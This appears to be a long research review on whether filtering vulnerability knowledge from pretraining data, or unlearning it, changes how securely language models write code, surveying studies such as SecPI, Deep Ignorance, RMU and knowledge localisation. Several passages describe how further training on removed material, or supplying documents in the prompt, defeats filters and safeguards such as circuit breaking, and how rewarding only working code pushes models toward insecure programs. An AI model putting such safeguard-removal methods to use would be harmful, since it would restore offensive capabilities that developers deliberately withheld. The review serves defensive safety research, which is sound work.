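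Training raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure on CWEval by an average of 9.3 percentage points across the four models. On BaxBench the average gain was only 2.3 points, and QwQ 32B went from 18.4% to 22.0%. These models did so poorly on BaxBench that the researchers first had to train them on its format.

Training also made QwQ 32B worse at writing programs that work. About 84% of its CWEval programs worked before training and about 71% after it (the first column of the table divided by the second). Its general programming score fell by 6.8 points. Two of the other models got slightly better at general programming, so training doesn't always cause this loss.

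SecPI could still be teaching new facts, since DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model and may know about weaknesses that QwQ 32B doesn't. Wang and colleagues ran several variations that help to answer this:

- When QwQ 32B trained on its own reasoning under the security prompt, its share of working and secure programs rose from 48.2% to 56.8%. That is more than half of the gain it made with DeepSeek-R1 as teacher, and the training text contained nothing that QwQ 32B could not already produce.

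- Training on practical tasks that the search had classified as unrelated to security still raised the share to 55.8%. Training on competition puzzles lowered it to 45.9%, so the tasks had to resemble real programming.

- A prompt that named the right weaknesses produced the most secure code from the untrained model. But it made worse training material than the special prompt, because the reasoning took the list as given and never worked out which weaknesses applied.

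- Training only on tasks about injection flaws, such as SQL injection, also helped with memory flaws, and the reverse. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the published table shows a larger share of programs that work and are secure than its figure for the secure share of working programs would allow.

Together these results suggest that SecPI mostly teaches a model to check for weaknesses, and that the model already knows much of what to check for. The method therefore depends on that knowledge. If a filter had removed everything about vulnerabilities from QwQ 32B's pretraining data, the model would have little knowledge to use when told to list relevant CWE types. DeepSeek-R1's examples could teach it about some weaknesses, but 1,327 tasks can't replace everything the filter removed.

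Reasoning alone seems to help less than reasoning about security. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reasoning models wrote secure code in 56% of tests and other models in 51% when prompts didn't mention security. A Veracode executive reports a wider gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 models in TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. The reasoning models passed at least 70% of Veracode's tests, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, passed 52%. He suggests that OpenAI may have trained the reasoning models on secure examples, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone.

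### Do better reviewers write safer code?

Among the five models in *Broken by Default*, those that detected the most flaws did not write the fewest. Mistral Large detected every flawed program but wrote slightly more flawed code than average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the least and came third in detection. The correlation between a model's detection rate and its rate of flawed code is about +0.2, but it should be strongly negative if knowing about vulnerabilities were enough to prevent them. Five models with fewer than 20 reviews each are too small a sample to rule out that relationship, but the data show no sign of it. Similarly, in the training experiments in the previous section, neither the CyberPal training nor Quan and colleagues' practice in finding flaws alone made a model's code more secure.

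Within each of the four SecPI models, the share of working programs that were secure rose as the reasoning mentioned more of the relevant weaknesses, except for one drop of less than a percentage point. But the untrained models all mentioned similar shares of the relevant weaknesses in their reasoning, between 14% and 18%, and the small differences between them don't match the differences in the security of their code. Security seems to depend on whether the model brings up the weakness while it is writing the code, which a separate detection test doesn't measure.

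### Three causes of insecure code

A model may write insecure code because it lacks the necessary knowledge, because nothing prompts it to use the knowledge it has, or because its training rewarded only code that works. Withholding data affects each cause differently, and the effect depends on which data the developer removes:

| Cause | Removing explanations of vulnerabilities | Removing flawed code |
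|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Makes the problem worse | May help, by giving the model safer habits |
| Unused knowledge | Changes little by default, but makes reminders less effective | May help, because the model falls back on habit |
| Rewards only for working code | Doesn't change the reward | May help at first, but later rewards can undo it |

**Missing knowledge** leaves a model unable to find a flaw even when asked to look for it. This may explain the 19 flawed programs that models missed in the *Broken by Default* review. It may also explain why 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's working BaxBench programs were still vulnerable when the prompt listed the vulnerabilities to avoid, although the model may instead have lacked skill in applying the advice. The recognition argument describes only this one of the three causes, and it seems to explain a minority of the flaws in these tests. Missing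 knowledge would presumably explain more in a model trained without any material on vulnerabilities.

**Unused knowledge** is the best explanation when a model detects a flaw in its own code, or writes safer code after a reminder that contains no new information. Removing security explanations from the training data might then barely change the code the model writes unprompted, and a developer who tested only that code could conclude that the filter was harmless. The model would do worse when a user asked for secure code. For the unfiltered QwQ 32B, the special prompt raised the secure share of working programs from 57.5% to 77.6%. A filter that removed the underlying knowledge could erase much of that 20-point gain, along with the option of training the model to write safer code without the prompt.

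Models' failure to use what they know also strengthens the imitation argument, because removing flawed code from the training data can change what a model writes by default, even if it never considers vulnerabilities. In Veracode's latest evaluation (2026), which covered four weaknesses and included no security instructions, models avoided SQL injection in 84% of tests but log injection in only 13%. In log injection, a program copies a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, so the visitor can forge entries. Veracode attributes the low score to the difficulty of following data through several functions. Programmers' habits may also contribute, since database code usually uses placeholders, which prevent SQL injection, while few programmers clean what they write to a log.

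**Rewards for working code** can lead a model to write unsafe programs during post-training. If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes functional tests, an unsafe calculator earns the same reward as a safe one and is easier to write. Removing unsafe calculators from the pretraining data wouldn't prevent this, because the model can learn to write them by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

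Developers of commercial models rarely publish their rewards, so the evidence for this cause is indirect. In the BaxBench experiments, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked in an agent that could run and correct its code, the share of programs that worked rose from 53.6% to 59.5%, but the share that both worked and were secure fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. When the agent also received the list of vulnerabilities, that share rose to 39.0%, the best result for this model. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* shows a similar pattern with GPT-5.5. Its code worked in 62.6% of tasks in OpenAI's agent Codex and 84.9% in a rival agent, Cursor, but the secure share was almost the same, at 22.4% and 24.0%. Repeated testing and correction improves whatever the tests measure, and the tests an agent runs on its own code rarely include an attack.

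## Experiments that filter dangerous science from pretraining data

Nobody appears to have trained a capable coding model without explanations of vulnerabilities. ShayBenMoshe proposed this in the original list, and the recognition argument is a case against it. Researchers have run similar experiments on other dangerous subjects, mainly biology. They train one model on all the data and another on the same data without the subject, then compare the two models' knowledge. The results bear on whether filtering makes a model less useful to attackers, but none of these experiments tested the security of code that the models wrote.

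### How much knowledge a filter keeps out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model saw 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of better material, with extra science. The researchers wanted to remove facts about dual-use biology that are related to biological weapons but harmless enough to use in a public test. Their filter has three steps:

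1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left a list of 6,178.
2. A program searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the web documents pass at this point.
3. A small classifier reads the rest. It removes a document if any part of it has more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

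The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The "strong" filter removes every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later material. The "weak" filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the later material, where it removed 5.0%. On a test set, the word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

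| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on the first two tests, so the multiple-choice results stay well above chance. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, the public test these questions come from. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second row's test, models can't compare the options, and the filtered models score about the same as guessing.

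Filtering does not seem to have reduced general knowledge. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test and could easily be chance, since only one model was trained with each filter.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained new models on the rest. They compared six candidate classifiers, of five kinds:

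- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content
- a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a comparison of two models, which flags a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a list of names associated with such weapons

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their filters, so they had language models write some by answering harmless science questions and questions from WMDP. On these artificial documents, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score (0.96) and the small fine-tuned model came second (0.94). Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small model. The model pretrained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions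 than one pretrained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, which is also a problem for static analysers.

The final filter used only the small model. At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the margin above chance on multiple-choice questions, and all of it when the model scored each answer separately.

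Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code. But for code they measured how well the model predicts existing programs. Those include flawed ones, so a model could do equally well on that measure and still write more vulnerabilities. They describe the model's size only as "medium", and its score of 33.7% shows that it had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. The evidence that filtering removes dangerous knowledge from models that really have it therefore comes from models that had fairly little.

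### When the labels are wrong

A filter fails wherever its labels fail, and labels are a weak point for code. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that tolerates mistakes better. It keeps the unwanted material in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a set of parameters that the developer can delete. This is called knowledge localisation, and it works as follows:

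1. Reserve a small part of every layer of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When a text has the label "unwanted", update only the reserved part.
3. When a text has the label "wanted", switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

In practice, once the reserved part of the model has specialised in the unwanted subject, most of the learning from unlabelled text on that subject happens there too, even though the fourth step lets such text update the whole model.

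Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter using the same labels would have left all of the unlabelled Spanish text in the training data.

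They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general performance, this model knew less biology than models trained with either of two filters, one of which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This method required about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

A follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), adds a small module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module removes most of what the model learned about its subject. A developer could therefore train one model, then give trusted users the version with the cybersecurity module and everyone else the version without it.

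Roland and colleagues compared this use of modules with ordinary filtering, which needs a separate model for each combination of subjects. The two methods performed about equally well when all the data was labeled. When only half was labeled, the filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the models with modules.

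The "cybersecurity" data, however, consists of about 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The main training set kept 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, including the joined queries, and 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text, which presumably includes plenty of security tutorials. The main results measure how well the models predict text, averaged over the removed subjects. The experiment therefore tests withholding some security research, and it can't show whether the models became worse at breaking into systems or at writing secure code.

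Localisation might also work less well on code than on Spanish. Spanish text looks very different from English, so one part of a network can easily specialise in it. A vulnerable function can differ from its repaired version by a single line, so the two would probably update the same parameters.

### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further on the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this risk by training their own models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by safety training after pretraining. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text also undid the later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

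In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs less than $100. In their own experiments on models of protein sequences, restoring what a filter had removed cost at most about $80.

O'Brien and colleagues expected computing to be cheap and argue that suitable data would be the bottleneck for an attacker. Their own attack used a ready-made collection of papers, and they note that creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous biology would have to find or write material that experts try not to publish.

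Estimates of how much further training an attacker needs vary enormously:

| Experiment | Subject removed | Parameters | Further training on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |

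The last row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which removed the most medical 20% of an educational web corpus. Part of the gap comes from how Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery. They counted the filtered model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and some of that improvement may come from learning the papers' style. They also chose the settings that worked fastest for the attacker. Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens of biology in every training step, so they couldn't have detected such a quick recovery. Quoting "300 million tokens" as the general strength of a pretraining filter would be a mistake.

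Glarou and Jaggi added a second safeguard that made the attack require about 20 times the resources. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to predict medical text worse. The filter alone also affected biology, a neighbouring subject it was meant to preserve. The largest model's predictions of correct biology answers worsened by 0.44 on their scale, about a third of the 1.27 decline for medicine, while general subjects changed by only 0.03.

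### Separating security from programming

For a coding model, the subject next to security is programming. The word lists that researchers have built for biology and security suggest that security is much closer to programming than dangerous biology is to its own neighbouring subject. The list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "infectious laryngotracheitis virus", "phlebovirus" and "eukaryotic initiation factor 2", which rarely appear in writing about anything else.

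*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that inserts a marker before hazardous sentences instead of deleting them. Its keywords for practical cybersecurity text include "shellcode" and "SQL injection", but also "printf", "malloc", "free" and "sizeof". The last four are among the most common words in C, and a program can't easily return an array of integers without "malloc" or something like it. A filter that relied on these keywords would therefore remove much of the code that teaches a model C. However, the keywords only had to separate practical from conceptual sentences in a collection already about attacks, and nobody proposed running them on all of GitHub.

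Prose is easier to filter. *RedSage* (2026) introduces a language model specialised in cybersecurity. The researchers fine-tuned a small classifier to find security text in web data to train it on. A developer could use such a classifier to discard the same text. That would implement the broad version of ShayBenMoshe's proposal fairly well, but not the narrower version, which keeps defensive tutorials.

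*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous security requests, divides work on a vulnerability into three stages that a narrower filter might treat differently. An analysis explains the flaw, a proof of concept triggers it harmlessly (by crashing the program, for example), and an exploit uses it for an attack. A filter could keep the analyses and remove the exploits. It is harder to decide whether to keep proofs of concept, because maintainers use them to check fixes. A filter also couldn't rely on how programmers label their files, since public projects often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

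Biologists can sometimes label dangerous data with little work. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, according to Maiwald and colleagues. A public database already records which virus each genome belongs to. The closest equivalent in software is a CVE number, but most flawed code never receives one.

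### What a filtered model can work out

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects. If strong models rediscovered whatever a developer withheld, as some object, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have shrunk as models improved. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models also learn the details of a subject, which requires text about it.

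Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. They compared models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It rose by 0.071 for models that had never seen a viral protein, so they got about a third of the benefit of scale from other proteins alone. On non-viral proteins, both kinds improved equally.

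This is good evidence that the effect of filtering doesn't automatically fade as models get larger, and it counts against the rediscovery objection for factual knowledge. But the result probably doesn't carry over to finding vulnerabilities.

 

The models in these experiments only predicted sequences or text, whereas a coding agent can test its guesses by running the program. Many of the facts in WMDP, such as what researchers observed in a particular animal experiment, can't be derived by reasoning about biology, but heap overflows follow from ordinary knowledge of C.

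Earlier studies found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into toxic answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies. By that standard, filtering should work well for the details of one CVE but poorly for an understanding of memory errors, which is spread across bug reports, manuals and millions of programs.

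### Looking it up and training it back in

To test whether a filtered model could use dangerous information it had never learned, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented them from doing so. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

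O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same information without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work. A coding agent that finds a description of a vulnerability can write the exploit and run it. Coding agents also normally open files and read documentation, so the open-book test is closer to their everyday conditions than the closed-book one.

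The same weakness could be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when the user is trusted. For a coding model, the developer could supply defensive guidelines to all users and exploit techniques only to penetration testers.

If a filtered model's weights are public, an attacker can train it on the kind of material that was removed. A shortage of such data protects filtered biology models, but there is little shortage in cybersecurity, where Metasploit and the CVE list are both public. An attacker could also train the model on capture-the-flag exercises instead of documents, with a computer checking each attempt. Nobody has measured how quickly that would restore a filtered coding model's security skills, but the feedback, like the data, is much easier to get than in biology.

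Properly testing whether filtering reduces a model's ability to attack software would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000 for training models that are far too weak to carry out an intrusion. Multiple-choice questions can show whether such models know facts about biological viruses, but a test of attack ability requires models good enough at programming to attempt an attack. Researchers would need to train two of them, one with filtered data and one without, which probably only a large developer could afford.

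### What developers say they filter

Filtering is common among leading developers, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tests removing single tokens instead of whole documents. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as examples, including the model card for gpt-oss, two models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. But O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

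The filtering described in some newer statements is no more ambitious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

Anthropic's published experiment covers weapons of mass destruction, not cybersecurity. Chen and colleagues connect it to the company's commitment to limit the spread of information that could help people with basic technical training build such weapons. No leading developer appears to have described a pretraining filter for cybersecurity material or explained why it doesn't use one. A likely reason is that security material overlaps with programming material, and removing too much of the latter would hurt a developer that sells coding agents much more than removing too much virology.

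## What a model can no longer recognise after filtering or unlearning

According to the recognition argument, a model that has never read about vulnerabilities can't recognise them. The experiments that come closest to testing this claim either filtered toxic language or medical content out of pretraining data, or used unlearning to remove knowledge of cyberattacks from finished models. Their results differ on how much recognition a model loses, largely because they tested recognition of different things.

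### Toxic text

Websites use language models to moderate comments, so a developer may want a model that recognises insults and threats but doesn't write them. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether filtering the training data can produce such a model. They filtered web documents with a toxicity classifier at several thresholds and pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. The mildest filter removed 2% of the data and the strictest 39%.

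Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with stricter toxicity filters wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even after every model was fine-tuned on labelled examples. A shortage of data doesn't explain the loss, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data instead produced the model that identified toxicity best on every test set.

The loss in recognition can be small. A related experiment on another collection left out books, the source with the most toxic language. The average identification score on four tests fell from 88.6 to 87.5, and toxic output fell by about 6%.

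A toxicity filter mostly removes bad examples and leaves articles about hate speech in the data, so it is more like a static analyser that removes flawed functions than a topic classifier that removes security tutorials. If code behaves like toxic text, removing flawed code could make a model slightly worse at spotting flaws, even if the developer keeps every tutorial. The comparison is loose, though, because insults have their own vocabulary, while the joined query looks much like any other line of code. A model may therefore learn little about recognising it from examples that aren't marked as flawed.

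### More toxic text, easier steering

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to training data instead of removing it. They kept about 20 billion tokens of clean web text constant and mixed in increasing amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They trained two models with about one billion parameters on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements.

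They also examined how clearly the models represented toxicity internally, using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the text it has just processed is toxic. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. More importantly, probes on more of its heads reached high accuracy.

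A possible explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all others, and a value of 1 means that it shares a line with one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as they added examples of it. If toxicity shares its direction with something harmless, pushing a model away from toxicity also damages the harmless ability.

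They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. Steering shifts the activity of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minorities and other groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
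| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

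The score of 2.6 overstates the method's benefit, because strong steering also made that model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Medium steering of the 4chan model harmed prediction about as much as strong steering of the clean model. Between those two, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which did little harm to either model's predictions, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets.

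This suggests that a model pretrained on flawed code might write more vulnerabilities at first but respond better to later training in secure coding, a possibility the imitation argument leaves out. For example, SVEN's secure prefix steered a model that had presumably been trained on plenty of both secure and flawed code. Experiments with cleaned code should therefore compare the models again after security training, because people use models only after post-training.

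### Removing medicine token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that models could be easier to control on a subject that had been filtered out of their training data. They filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about growing vegetables could lose a remark on food poisoning and keep the rest. Their method has four steps:

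1. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a topic. Claude models described and sorted these features, and 600 medical ones remained after a quality check.
2. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of the 600 features. A neighbouring token also counts if it activates at least one, so that the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
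3. A small classifier learns from these labels and screens the entire corpus.
4. During pretraining, the model either reads the medical tokens without learning to predict them, or sees a placeholder where they were.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more biology knowledge than removing documents. Both filters had more effect on larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with placeholders for the removed tokens, and about 1/30 to match a model trained with the document filter. The models trained on filtered data scored close to guessing on two medical exams, and one model's reply to a user described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

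The largest models were then trained to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford don't explain in detail why the document filter failed. The filter may have left scattered medical words in other documents, so medicine never became clearly unfamiliar to the model. A document-level security filter could have the same problem, because words such as "buffer" and "injection" are common in ordinary programming text.

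### Recognising a topic and judging a case

Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the toxicity experiments. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect that the subject is missing from its training data, whereas identifying toxic text depends on how familiar words are used in context. The same word can be an insult in one sentence and harmless in another.

Models trained on filtered data could still recognise medical text but had trouble telling what kind of medicine it was about. A probe could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in these models as in the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease.

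A model trained without security text could probably learn to refuse a request for an exploit, because the request contains unfamiliar terms. It couldn't rely on such terms to find SQL injection in an old web shop, because a query built by joining strings contains none.

The medical experiment suggests that a developer can filter a subject out of the training data and still train the model to refuse questions about it, which would make the model less useful to attackers. But the experiment does not address the recognition argument, since it gives no reason to think that the same model could review code.

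Refusals might also become less precise. Rathi and Radford note that filtering doesn't allow fine control over different subjects within the removed material. A model unfamiliar with both repairing and exploiting heap overflows may refuse a maintainer along with an attacker, because the filter has removed the knowledge it needs to tell their requests apart.

### Unlearning cyberattacks

Researchers have removed cyber knowledge more often by unlearning than by filtering, because unlearning starts from a finished model and costs far less. Much of this work uses WMDP, the public test that supplied the hazardous biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the test and an unlearning method called RMU.

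WMDP has 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. They follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. More than 60% concern finding vulnerabilities and preparing exploits, including 300 that ask the model to review a function. The researchers tried to choose mainly offensive knowledge, but maintainers also need to know how to review functions. The researchers acknowledge that unlearning in cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users the original model.

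RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It changes how a model represents offensive text internally, using two collections of text and a loss with two terms:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

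$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here *M*(*t*) is the list of numbers that represents token *t* at one chosen layer, before ("old") and after ("new") the change. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets its length. The first term pushes every token of offensive text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers with no useful information. The second term, weighted by *α*, penalises any change in how the model represents harmless text.

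Li, Pan and colleagues used RMU on three models to remove hazardous biology and cyber knowledge together. They then tested the models on WMDP and on MMLU, which has sections on computer security and on college computer science. All scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25%:

| Model | WMDP cyber questions | Computer security | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
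| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

All three models lost more percentage points on ordinary computer security than on the hazardous questions, but they had started with higher scores on ordinary security. Measured by the margin above guessing, RMU removed 79 to 84% of the models' knowledge on WMDP's cyber questions and 40 to 64% of their knowledge of ordinary computer security. The overall MMLU scores hardly show the loss of ordinary security knowledge, because computer security is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

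The choice of texts explains part of the damage. The researchers collected the offensive text by searching GitHub for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial", "dynamic analysis" and "firewall bypass", then had a language model select the passages with the most detailed instructions for attacks. But maintainers also use fuzzers and dynamic analysis. The harmless text came from Wikipedia, so it contained little about defensive security for RMU to preserve. The researchers had also built a harmless cybersecurity collection, but they didn't use it because RMU worked better with text that differed more from the material it was meant to remove. Even that collection came from searches for subjects such as databases and operating systems, not secure coding.

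This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the recognition argument, because defensive knowledge disappeared along with offensive knowledge. But the test is multiple-choice, and a model can fail it and still routinely write parameterised queries. RMU also works differently from a filter. It disrupts the processing of anything that resembles the offensive text, and the researchers suggest that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. A filtered model would process a security question normally but have less knowledge to draw on. Further training on the removed subject can also largely reverse this kind of unlearning.

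### Unlearning since RMU

Researchers claim that newer methods remove less by accident, but they often judge these methods by tests that would miss the loss of security knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still measures success on WMDP by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU questions, using Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. *AGT^AO* (2026) uses the same model and cites a college computer science score of 51.0, up from 50.0, as evidence that computing knowledge survived. RMU also barely changed that score, yet it lowered the computer security score by 20 points. A sample answer in *AGT^AO* is more relevant, though it is only one answer. In it, the treated model correctly explains which kind of fuzzer is most likely to reach every line of a program.

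A lower score on WMDP's cyber questions is also somewhat hard to interpret. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the text used for unlearning contains the knowledge that the questions test. For 46.1% of the questions, the correct answer shares a keyword with that text, but many of these matches may be accidental. In one match, the question was about the return address in a program's memory, but the text mentioned the hardware address of a network card. *SHRED* judged only one of the first five matches genuine.

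Five questions are far too few to estimate how much of the test covers facts that aren't in the text. But if most of it does, a method that lowers the score on the whole test to chance has probably damaged the model's security knowledge in general. A more precise method might leave the score higher and so look worse on the benchmark.

Other researchers try to make models unlearn code rather than facts. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) sets up tests for removing copyrighted code, outdated functions and insecure code. It takes the insecure examples from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests published by Meta, and uses HumanEval to check that the model can still program. HumanEval doesn't measure whether the model still recognises the flaws it has stopped writing.

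*UNBIND* (2026) leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters its internal activity only when it detects that the model is about to reproduce unwanted code. In tests on two models, it cut such reproduction by 97 to 99% while largely preserving general programming ability. A developer might use something similar to stop a model from copying a known flawed function from memory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the tests by Wu and colleagues. It would be less useful against a flaw like the joined query, which can be written in countless ways. Anyone with the weights could also run the model without the intervention.

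### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have removed cyber knowledge from a model, by filtering or by unlearning, and then measured how securely the model writes code. The most informative version would pretrain five models that differ only in their data:

| Removed from the data | What a comparison with the unfiltered model would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (the model for comparison) |
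| Exploits, attack techniques and CVE records | Whether offensive knowledge is separable, as ShayBenMoshe's reply assumes |
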